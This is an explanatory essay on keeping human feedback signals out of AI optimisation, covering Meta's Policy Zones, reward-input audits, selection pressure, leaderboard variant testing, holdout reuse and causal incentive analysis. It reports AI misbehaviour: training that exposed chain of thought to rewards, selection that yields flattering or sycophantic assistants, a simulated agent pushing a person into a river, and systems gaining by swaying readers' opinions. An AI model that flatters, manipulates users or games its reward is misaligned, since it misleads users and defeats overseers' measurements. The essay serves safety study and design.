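If the output table lacks the label, the system may add it automatically when the intention is clear. Otherwise, the engineer gets an error message with suggested fixes.

The research assistant's company could label data READER_EDITS, which would allow its use only for reporting and alarms. The analyst's file of clean summaries would then need the same label, so a job that trains the assistant could not read it.

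At Meta, a model training job takes on the labels of the data it reads and passes them to everything it writes, including temporary tables and the finished model. According to Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025), which covers data from the company's AI glasses, a job starts only if its purpose is permitted for every dataset it uses.

### Tracing where data came from

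Engineers have to find the data flows before they can control them. Data lineage is a record of how data moves, for example from the edit log to a table and then to a model. Meta (2025) says it uses these records to decide where to install Policy Zones and to look for new flows afterwards.

Some of Meta's tools for collecting lineage read program code without running it. Others sample data while a program runs and compare its inputs with its outputs. If a dating-app user enters "Buddhist" and the same word appears in a log, the match is strong evidence of a flow. But if a program receives a list of two religions and writes only the number 2, nothing matches. Meta treats this as a low-confidence flow and passes it to human reviewers.

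This could be a problem for traces, because programs usually turn them into numbers. The correction from 210 to 120 may be a single −1 by the time it reaches a reward. Meta doesn't rely on matching values in its warehouse or training systems, because there it can extract the data flow from database queries and job settings. The problem is greater in ordinary application code, which is also where a company might calculate rewards from live use.

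Lineage is most useful after somebody finds a problem and needs to reconstruct what happened. If an engineer discovers that the assistant has become vague, she can trace its training data back and check whether any came from the edit log. The records can get very large. Jha and Aydin's *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* describes a graph at Meta with billions of links.

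### How Meta introduced enforcement

Enforcing a new rule immediately could break products that already depend on the data, so Meta starts in a logging mode, which flags forbidden flows without blocking them. Engineers then review each flagged flow. They label the destination if the use is allowed and block the flow if it isn't. If the program doesn't actually use the restricted data or pass it on, they record an exception, which Meta calls reclassification. Once they have dealt with every violation, they turn on enforcement, and the system blocks any new forbidden flow.

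Reclassification prevents label creep, in which a label spreads to data that doesn't need it. Without reclassification, a program that read the messaging table for an unrelated reason would have all its output restricted. Reclassification can also introduce mistakes, so Meta allows it only under specific rules for each label. Meta also dropped an early policy language that could express complicated cases directly, because engineers struggled to work out why the system had blocked them.

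Meta's project took years. Meta writes that a complex requirement may involve hundreds or thousands of engineers, and that the checks were too slow for its busiest systems until it made them ten times more efficient. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists three approaches that Meta had to redesign: passing policies automatically from service to service, using one policy for every privacy requirement, and checking every data store at a single point. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) adds that it is difficult to keep labels consistent across very different systems.

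By July 2025, Meta reported the following scale for its batch systems, which process stored data in bulk:

| What Policy Zones handles | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| Datasets under access control | Millions |
| Data flows analysed | Tens of millions per day |
| Different queries | Hundreds of thousands |
| Checks of users' consent | Trillions per hour |
| Policy requirements for a single flow | Hundreds |

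These figures, which come from Meta itself, measure how much the system checks but not how many forbidden flows it misses. Meta acknowledges that it has trouble following data through some programs that aren't written as database queries, and it still keeps those programs' data separate. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, has alleged that Meta failed to comply fully with a 2020 privacy order, citing gaps that an independent assessor found in its privacy programme. The allegation is a reason to want outside tests of Policy Zones, though it doesn't show that the system fails.

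Microsoft and LinkedIn presented their own systems alongside Meta in IAPP's conference session *Automating Purpose Limitation with Meta, Microsoft, and LinkedIn* (2025). But there is no standard method. Kirti writes in *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses* that translating purpose limits into code is "not yet a well defined concept in the industry".

### What would have to change to control rewards

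Meta's system protects people from unwanted uses of their data. A company that adapted it for observe-only use, which is meant to keep a measurement meaningful, would have to change several of the system's rules.

The permitted purposes would need to be narrower than Meta's. Meta's labels separate business purposes and can allow training when the purpose fits, such as using messaging data to train a spam filter. If READER_EDITS allowed "improving the assistant", it would cover both an engineer investigating an error and an algorithm that penalises edits. The label would have to allow reporting and alarms but exclude training, rewards and choosing between versions.

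Exceptions for anonymous data would also have to be removed. An average over 10,000 readers reveals almost nothing about any one of them, so a privacy reviewer might reasonably remove the label. Meta can allow reclassification after a privacy-preserving calculation, such as one that adds random noise to hide individuals. But the average edit rate is what training would be used to lower. Similarly, a reader's consent can make an edit acceptable to use without making it a better measure of quality.

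Finally, a company would have to check every value that enters the reward function. Meta's checks on training mostly apply to whole jobs and the datasets they read, but a reward function might receive edits directly from the live product, as in the kind of training loop that Cursor uses.

### An approved list of reward inputs

One way to keep a trace out of the reward is an allowlist of permitted inputs. For the research assistant, it might contain a faithfulness score based on experts' ratings, the share of references that exist, and a penalty for excessive length. Each entry would name its data source and the person responsible. If the reward code tried to read any other input, the training run would stop. An allowlist is safer than a list of banned inputs, because a ban on "reader_edits" would not stop somebody from using a new column called "correction_rate_v2".

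The list is useful only if it matches what happens during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a case in which such a list might not have matched. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought (CoT), the text a model writes as it reasons, to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Reasoning text is not a human trace, but a similar error could expose readers' edits to the reward function.

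Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests inspecting 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function. If 8% of samples contained the forbidden information, the chance of missing it would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But 100 samples would probably miss a rarer error, such as an earlier one at Anthropic that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. The chance of including an affected sample would be less than 1%. Even at exactly 0.01%, an auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. That error occurred mostly near the end of training, so it would make sense to take more samples there.

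A second test changes the forbidden information and keeps everything else the same. The research assistant's company could take a logged example, change its record from "edited" to "accepted", and run the reward code again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, it depends on that record. A program can repeat this for thousands of examples. The company should also run the test before training, so that it can fix any leak before the model learns from it.

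Checking the inputs shows whether the reward function had access to the edit, while changing the record shows whether the edit affected the reward. In the discussion of Anthropic's error, one commenter argued that the reasoning text was irrelevant to the affected tasks, which included office work and computer use, because the reward depended only on whether the model completed them. Someone replied that a reward model might well penalise a stated intention to cheat. Changing the text and recalculating the reward would help to settle such a disagreement.

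Audits can also uncover old errors. OpenAI tries to keep reasoning text away from automated graders, but when it scanned past training runs, it found that some graders had seen this text, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

### Indirect leaks

A trace can still influence training when no edit record appears in the training data or the reward code.

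The approved list might include a "quality score" from a reward model trained to predict which summaries readers leave unedited. Changing an edit record would not affect this score, because the model's only input is the summary, so the company would have to examine the model's training data. Meta's practice of passing labels from data to models would help, provided the label also applied to the model's scores.

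**Synthetic data.** The company might train one model on unedited summaries, use it to write 50,000 new ones, and train the assistant on those. No reader has seen the new summaries, but they may be vague in the same way as the ones readers left alone. Redwood Research raises a similar concern about Anthropic's error, that later models could partly inherit its effects if they learn from the affected models' reasoning. The label would therefore have to pass from the edits to the first model, then to its summaries, and then to the assistant.

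Meta describes a small-scale version of this protection in its data classifier. The system hides existing privacy labels from the language model so that the model can't copy the answer. It also keeps any hidden field out of the rules it learns automatically, since a rule could otherwise reintroduce the answer.

The reader's published review cites the summary, and other people may post the assistant's answers on forums and vote for the ones they like. These public traces don't carry the company's labels, and the company may collect them when it next gathers web pages to train a model. Its engineers could filter out known copies of the assistant's answers and remove vote counts, but they would miss paraphrases. Removing every page that mentions the assistant would also discard useful text. A more practical rule would be to stop using citations or votes to decide which pages to keep, because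 using them this way would make them a selection target.

A trace can influence the reward through engineers who see the dashboard. Suppose the reward combines faithfulness and brevity, both of which are on the approved list. An engineer tries three weights for brevity and sees on the dashboard that readers edit 12% of summaries with the lowest weight, 9% with the middle one and 6% with the highest, so she keeps the highest. The shorter summaries may be better, or they may contain less to correct. Either way, she has used edits to choose the reward, and neither audit would detect it because the information passed through her rather than through a data pipeline.

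The company could set the weights before anyone sees the dashboard, or give the dashboard to a team that doesn't control the reward. But the engineers who train the assistant often need the edits to find faults. As a compromise, the company could show them individual edits and withhold the totals for each version. The correction from 210 to 120 might lead an engineer to a program that misreads tables in research papers, and she could fix the program without knowing which version gets fewer edits.

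Independent evaluation can help catch what these limits miss. When Meta scored one round of changes to its data classifier against labels from the same model, the classifier appeared to improve, but a fixed set of human-reviewed labels showed that it was drifting from the intended policy. Expert ratings of the summaries could test the higher weight on brevity in the same way.

### A signal that OpenAI monitors

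At least one AI developer has publicly described monitoring a human signal without optimising for it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses changes in people's mood to find faults in ChatGPT. Where users' settings allow, reasoning models search past conversations for signs that a user became more upset or frustrated. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong and group similar problems together. Sheahan writes that sentiment is "not treated as a goal or optimization target", but as a way to decide which conversations to examine.

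In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and its code deleted entire rows. The user's annoyed reply drew attention to the conversation, but the fault was in the code. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same kind of offer instead of doing the next obvious step, though each offer would have seemed harmless on its own.

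Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour. A worsening mood is therefore useful for finding violations but would make a poor reward. If 2% of other conversations broke the guidelines, for example, about 4% of these would, so training ChatGPT to prevent bad moods would mostly penalise it for conversations that had followed the guidelines. Such training could also teach ChatGPT to flatter people. A search based on mood may miss flattery too, since a user who enjoys it may show no frustration.

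Sheahan's use of sentiment fits the definition of observe-only use fairly well, because the reasoning models judge what ChatGPT did, not just how the user felt. The findings can still affect later models, since Sheahan suggests using them to find gaps in the guidelines and to direct safety work. However, the post describes no labels, access controls or audits that would keep the sentiment data out of training. It documents a policy for this analysis, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's training systems enforce it.

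## Is choosing between versions by a trace already optimisation?

Suppose the research assistant's company keeps all citation records out of its training data, reward code and reward models. Its engineers build 20 versions of the assistant with different settings, give each one to a random group of readers, and release the version whose summaries readers cite most. The citation rate is still an optimisation target, because the engineers select for it. OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had done well in A/B tests, involved this kind of selection as well as a training reward.

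### What the winner of 20 versions has won

Suppose first that the 20 versions are equally good and that readers cite 10% of the summaries from each. If the company tests each version on 2,500 summaries, chance alone makes the measured rates vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured rate will be about 11.1%, and the team may report an improvement that doesn't exist. A second test with new readers would give a rate of about 10%. The mistake does little damage, since the winner is as good as any other version.

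Now suppose the versions are still equally faithful to the papers, but some flatter the reader more than others. These differences shift the versions' true citation rates with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Together with the 0.6 points of chance variation, this gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 1 point, so the winner leads the average by about 1.87 points. Flattery accounts for about 1.2 of those points. The company has therefore released an assistant about 1.5 standard deviations more flattering than its average version, although nobody trained it to flatter or wanted it to.

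A bigger test makes this worse. With 100 times as many readers, chance has almost no effect on the results, and the winning version is about 1.87 standard deviations above average in flattery. In this case, collecting more data, the usual remedy for a noisy comparison, makes the company better at picking the most flattering version.

Repeating the selection can change the assistant as much as training would. If the engineers build the next 20 versions from the winner, and flattery varies around it as before, ten rounds of the smaller test raise flattery by about 15 standard deviations. Animal breeders do the same when they breed from the animals they like and then choose again among the offspring. The calculation assumes that flattery keeps varying between versions and that readers keep responding to it.

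### How much pressure a choice applies

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier measured how far training had moved a model, can also measure selection. Give each possible version a rank u between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest score. Before selection, every rank is equally likely. The best of n has a probability density of nuⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence between the two distributions is:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

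For n = 20 this is about 2.05. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence for a language model that writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The true divergence is smaller when several answers can tie.

Suppose the company instead uses citations only as a veto, rejecting any version whose citation rate falls in the worst 5% and picking among the rest without looking at citations. Each surviving version becomes 1/0.95 times as likely as before, so the divergence is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. The table compares several rules, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

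| Rule | Divergence | Average lead of the released version, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Veto the worst 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Veto the worst half | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Best of 20 | 2.05 | 1.87 |
| Veto the worst 95% | 3.00 | 2.06 |

A veto applies less pressure than a ranking when nearly every version passes, because a version gains nothing by exceeding the minimum. But the last row shows that a strict enough veto applies more pressure than a ranking of 20 versions.

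Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an inequality showing that a small divergence limits how much selection can change the proxy's average error. If the error always lies within a range of width W, the average can change by at most W × √(divergence ÷ 2). For the 5% veto, the limit is 16% of the range. For the best of 20, the formula gives 101%, which offers no protection because the average can't change by more than the full range anyway.

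Vetoes can still add up. Suppose each new version starts from the last release, and the company rejects it if its citation rate is among the worst 5% of changes to that release. If every round brings fresh, independent variation, 40 such vetoes have a combined divergence of 2.05, the same as one choice among 20. They also raise the citation rate by about 4.3 times the standard deviation of a single round, more than twice as much as the single choice does. This happens because the minimum rises with every release. If the company keeps the original minimum instead, the pressure fades once new versions pass it comfortably.

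A team can also get past a veto by repeating the test. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing one noisy test, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests.

### Selection compared with training and prompts

Wahi compares three ways of optimising a language model against a score: training its weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt (the standing instructions and examples it receives). Rewriting a prompt and keeping the wording that scores best is also a choice between versions. In one case from Wahi's earlier work, changing a prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge accepted a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

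The comparison uses a small invented example, which allows exact results. A system can produce five outputs, and each has a score on two proxies.

| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the commonest one. To find the result of picking the best of n, put the outputs in order of their proxy score and let F be the probability of drawing a given output or any that scores lower. The chance that this output wins is Fⁿ minus the same quantity for the output just below it. Wahi's formula gives these averages:

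| Candidates | Proxy A score | True reward under A | Proxy B score | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.847 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.871 | 0.588 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

With proxy A, choosing among eight candidates more than doubles the true reward, but choosing among 100 leaves it lower than at the start. With proxy B, choosing between only two candidates cuts the true reward by 42%. The proxy scores rise throughout, as in Gans's example, so a team can't tell from them whether the true reward is rising or falling.

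Wahi also ran the example with simple mathematical stand-ins for training and prompting. Under proxy A, the stand-in for training reached a true reward of about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 at its strongest setting. The stand-in for prompting ended at 0.60 because its limited range stopped it from concentrating on the rare output e. Under proxy B, the stand-in for prompting fell to 0.04 because the overrated output was already common.

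The example therefore gives no reason to think selection is safe just because it leaves the weights alone. The damage depends on where the proxy's errors lie and whether the method can reach them. Wahi ran no new experiments on language models, so the numbers illustrate this point but don't measure how often each case occurs in practice.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, the chatbot comparison website, is a large-scale example of version selection. Its leaderboard scores each model from visitors' votes using the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates a competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

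In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private variants on the site and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its 27 shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

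The researchers estimated the advantage by running a simulation and by submitting real models. In the simulation, they recorded the highest score among variants with different scores, but they report the result inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the detailed description gives about 50 points for 20. When they submitted two identical copies of one real model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

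LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain shrank towards zero as new users voted. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any company could submit private variants if the site had capacity.

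The operator is right about the identical copies. Their intervals extend roughly 21 points each way, so if these are the usual 95% intervals, a 17-point gap is ordinary chance. But luck can still affect the rankings for a while. With that much uncertainty, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 21 points above their average, and a 17-point gap spanned four places on the leaderboard.

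The deeper disagreement is about variants that really do differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, objects that the simulation mixes luck with true differences in score, and argues that a benchmark should help a company find its best model. LMArena also wrote, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. This is a good defence if votes are the underlying value. But if they are only a proxy for it, true differences in score are a more serious problem than luck, because a variant that wins by luck will lose its advantage in fresh votes, while one that wins by flattering users will keep it. In the Search Arena votes, for example, users approved of irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

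A company may go as far as customizing a model to please voters, as Meta's entry shows. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's description of the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and that it would add the version available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would let readers allow for the number of attempts. The limit would also reduce the pressure of a single round, lowering the upper bound on divergence from 2.33 for 27 variants to 0.43 for three. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena had a reputation to defend, but the arithmetic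 doesn't depend on either interest.

The operator has since adopted a narrower remedy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows companies to test multiple variants and receive the results privately, but if a model was tested before its release, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive afterwards. This corrects the published score, but companies can still use the private results to choose which variant to release. Arena tells its users that their feedback can "directly influence which models move forward".

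### The reusable holdout

Many teams can't collect fresh votes for each version, so they check every version against the same limited set of examples, called a holdout because they keep it out of training. Each result influences what they try next, so the holdout gradually becomes part of the tuning.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 records each. Every record had 10,000 random attributes and a label assigned by the equivalent of a coin toss. A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a rule to predict the label. The rule appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50% because the attributes were unrelated to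 the labels.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of records that a rule predicts correctly.

1. The algorithm calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
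3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the company wants a rule that predicts which summaries readers will edit, and uses Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 percentage points. One rule is right for 71% of the training summaries and 70% of the holdout, so Thresholdout will normally return 71%. Another is right for 74% of the training summaries but 65% of the holdout, so it will return about 65%. The team has then used one unit of its budget to learn that the second rule overfitted, meaning that it fitted chance patterns in the training set.

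With high probability, every answer is close to the true average in the population from which the data came. Suppose the analyst asks m questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, with a probability of failure of at most β. For a budget of B, the required size of the holdout is then of the order of

(ln(m/β) ÷ τ²) × √B

apart from a slowly growing factor. Extra questions are cheap because m appears only inside a logarithm, while four times as many overfitted rules require about twice as much data. The constants in the proof are demanding, and the researchers used less noise in their experiment than it requires. Even so, the algorithm stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout.

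Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which is mathematically similar to a veto because it answers only yes or no and allows a limited number of failures. Suppose an acceptable version chosen in advance has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing the check by bad luck. If the team may see no more than two failures, it could have received at most 211 different patterns of answers by its 20th question. The chance that the 20th version fails by bad luck is then at most 211 in 100,000, or about 1 in 470, even if the team designed that version in response to the earlier answers.

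### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses a similar problem in machine learning competitions. Competitors submit predictions, and the organiser scores them against hidden labels and publishes the best score so far. A competitor who has learned nothing about the task can still raise their score by submitting random guesses, keeping those that are right more than half the time, and combining them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions scored on 4,000 hidden labels would produce an entry that is about 57% accurate on those labels but right only half the time on any other data.

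The Ladder reveals less. It publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed margin, only if a submission beats the previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score, so the competitor can't tell whether the new submission was slightly better or much worse. Most random guesses therefore yield no usable information. Even without a margin, only about seven of 400 guesses would set a new record on average.

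The guarantee covers the best score so far, not the score of every submission. After k submissions and with n hidden labels, the difference between the published best score and the true best is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard with k submissions and n labels, the attack can produce an error of order √(k/n). With 4,000 labels, raising the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 would multiply that error by ten but raise the Ladder's limit by only about 11%. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can achieve an error of lower order than √((log k)/n).

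A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin by a significance test was tried on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle. Its rankings were very close to the original ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because that competition had suffered little overfitting, this test shows that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

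The Ladder is weaker against a competitor with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a team splits its attempts between 27 accounts, the leaderboard could therefore need about 27 times as many labels.

### Why neither method repairs a biased measure

Both methods protect against mistaking a feature of one sample for one of the whole population. Their guarantees apply to the average of whatever the company measures. If it measures edits, they can help it estimate how often readers in general would edit the summaries, but not how often readers should edit them.

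Suppose readers edit 9% of the summaries from a careful version and 6% from a vague one, because vague sentences contain less to correct. With enough data, the Ladder will correctly publish 6% as the new record, and Thresholdout will confirm the figure if it is the same in the training and holdout sets. Both algorithms work correctly, but the company still chooses the worse assistant. In terms of M = G + error, they control the part of the error that comes from limited sampling, but not the part that would remain even with data from every reader.

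They also assume the data come from a fixed population. If the assistant changes how readers behave, or readers learn that edits influence releases, last year's holdout may no longer represent them. A new sample would solve that problem but still reflect readers' liking for confident, vague or flattering summaries. Wahi makes a similar distinction between new inputs and new evaluators. If a biased judge scores new examples, the test can reveal that a system has memorised the old ones, but it can miss a trick that works on the judge for any example.

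### A release procedure with little pressure

The company therefore needs an independent measure, such as experts' ratings of faithfulness, to choose between versions. The edit rate can then serve as a warning that prompts an expert to inspect a version. If a high edit rate automatically blocks a release, the rate is a veto measure. This goes beyond observe-only use, but it applies little optimisation pressure if it rarely rejects a version.

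The company should write down the threshold before the test. For example, if readers edit 10% of summaries when it makes the rule, it might decide to inspect any version whose summaries they edit more than 15% of the time. A team that sees a result of 15.4% then can't decide that the limit should have been 16%. The threshold should also stay the same across releases unless there is a reason other than the latest results to change it, because resetting it to match each new best version creates the rising minimum described above.

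Each version should get one test of a fixed length, and the company should keep a record of every test, including tests of abandoned versions. The record prevents a team from retesting a bad version until it passes. It also helps anyone reading the results judge how much of a winner's lead is luck, which they can't do if they see only the winner.

The engineers who tune the assistant should receive the result as a pass or a warning. If 19 of 20 versions pass, they can't tell which of the 19 had the fewest edits, so they can't select for few edits. They can see the exact rates after the company has chosen a release and fixed the settings for the next round. A delay alone gives limited protection, since a team can still use last quarter's rates to plan its next versions, so it is safer to report totals that combine several versions.

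Somebody has to see the current figures, because an alarm would come too late if they were held back until next quarter. As with the dashboard, that person shouldn't tune the assistant or choose its releases, and should pass on individual faults but not totals. Wahi recommends a similar separation for automated systems, in which the component that proposes changes doesn't get unrestricted feedback from the data used to test them. In a small company where one person does both jobs, a program could hold the totals and report only whether a version has crossed the threshold.

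These restrictions prevent the company from using some valuable information. It can't favour a version for its lower edit rate, even if readers edit it less because it is more accurate, and the experts may miss a small improvement that edits from thousands of readers would have revealed. The company can recover some of this information by asking the experts to examine summaries from different versions on which readers made similar edits, without telling them which version produced each summary. If the experts find a real fault, the engineers can fix it on that evidence.

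## Can a system be built with no reason to influence the trace?

Suppose the research assistant's company has removed citations from its training data and reward code, and experts choose between versions without seeing citation rates. The company still has to reward the assistant for something. If it chooses subscription renewals, the assistant could still gain by making readers more inclined to cite, because readers who cite a summary may be more likely to renew.

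Labels and access controls can't detect this influence because it passes through readers' decisions, not a database. Some researchers have therefore tried to design objectives under which a system gains nothing by influencing people in certain ways.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find out which variables a system could gain by influencing. Such a diagram contains the system's decision, the reward it is trained to raise, and other relevant variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop.

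For the research assistant, a small diagram could be:

summary → reader's opinion → citation → reward

Another arrow runs directly from the summary to the citation, because readers also cite a summary for its content. Here, the reader's opinion is whether they are convinced the migraine drug works.

Suppose the assistant can write either a careful summary or a one-sided one that omits the unfavourable trials. The careful summary leaves 20% of readers convinced, and the one-sided summary leaves 80%. The table gives the chance that a reader cites each summary.

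| Summary | Reader undecided | Reader convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 50% |
| One-sided | 30% | 70% |

If the reward is 1 for a citation and 0 otherwise, the careful summary earns 0.42 on average (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5). The one-sided summary earns 0.62, so training favours it.

### The test for a control incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. Take the system's best decision and leave everything about it unchanged, except that one variable, X, behaves as it would have done under some other decision, d. The system has a control incentive over X if this changes the expected reward:

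E[reward, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[reward]

If several policies are equally good, this must hold for all of them. In the example, the best decision is the one-sided summary, which earns 0.62. If readers saw that summary but kept the opinions the careful summary would have given them, it would earn only 0.38. The assistant therefore has a control incentive over readers' opinions.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that the diagram alone shows where such incentives are possible. Some set of numbers would create a control incentive over a variable if, and only if, a route along the arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. The real numbers may not create an incentive even when there is such a route, but without one there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are.

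In the small diagram, the route from the summary to the reward passes through the opinion and the citation, so the system could have an incentive to influence both. Deleting the arrow from citation to reward removes these incentives. The company then needs another reward, such as an expert's score for faithfulness.

| Reward | Incentive to influence readers' opinions | Incentive to influence citations |
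|---|---|---|
| Citations | Possible | Possible |
| Expert's score | None | None |
| Expert's score and renewals | Possible if opinions affect renewals | Possible if citing affects renewals |

The assistant no longer has a reason to influence the reader, but it does have a reason to impress the expert, because its reward now depends on how the expert scores the summary.

Everitt and colleagues discuss another solution for a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The system could instead be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. It would then earn nothing by changing the user's opinions. The predictions must reflect those original preferences, so the developers might train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

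This would not make citations observe-only, because the reward would still come from a model trained on them.

### When the diagram is wrong

The test is only reliable if the diagram is accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that someone must know the causal relationships to draw it, that it doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and that it is poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The company might correctly delete the arrow from citation to reward but overlook an engineer who adjusts the reward after looking at citation rates.

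Choosing between versions can also restore a missing arrow. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes "consequence-invariant" training, in which the real-world effects of a predictor's predictions play no part in shaping it. This excludes rewarding the predictor for those effects and choosing among saved versions by the errors they make after release, the kind of selection that can expose a hidden incentive.

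### Leaving the reader's opinion out of the calculation

For rewards that depend on people's opinions, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose calculating the reward as though the system had no effect on those opinions. They call a variable, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write down a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm.

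The designer picks a default action and works out what value the delicate variable would have had after it. The system's reward for any other action then uses that value:

Path-specific reward = E[reward, with the chosen action and the delicate variable as it would be under the default action]

Suppose the company's default is a plain list of references, which leaves 10% of readers convinced. The careful summary now earns 0.41 (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5) and the one-sided summary earns 0.34 (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). The one-sided summary gets no credit for the readers it persuaded, so training favours the careful one.

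The result depends on the choice of default. If more than a third of readers would be convinced after seeing the references, the one-sided summary scores highest again, because convinced readers like it so much. Under this objective, the assistant can't gain by convincing people, but it can still gain by pleasing those who are already convinced.

The company also has to estimate how often readers with the default opinions would cite each summary. The 30% in the table comes from the few readers whom the one-sided summary failed to convince. They may be unusually sceptical, in which case ordinary undecided readers would cite that summary more often.

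The effects of several summaries in a row are harder to estimate, because an early summary may change what the reader asks next, and the new question affects both their later opinion and their later citations. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't generally separate these effects beyond a single step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. They suggest simulating a trusted default policy where possible. Otherwise, the designer can use a rule for how opinions normally change, or assume that opinions stay as they were at the start.

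### Removing the incentive does not remove the influence

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a small simulated world. An agent could take a long path to an ice cream, which melted on the way, for a reward of 1, or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person was standing on the short path. The ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and took the short path. The agent with a path-specific objective, which treated the person's position as delicate, took the long path. If the person had fallen into the river by accident, this agent took the short path, so it could still respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

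They also used a simulation, borrowed from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives, in which users gradually become more interested in whatever a recommendation system shows them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences and hardly reduced the system's accuracy. The preferences still drifted because even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones naturally showed people more of the same topics.

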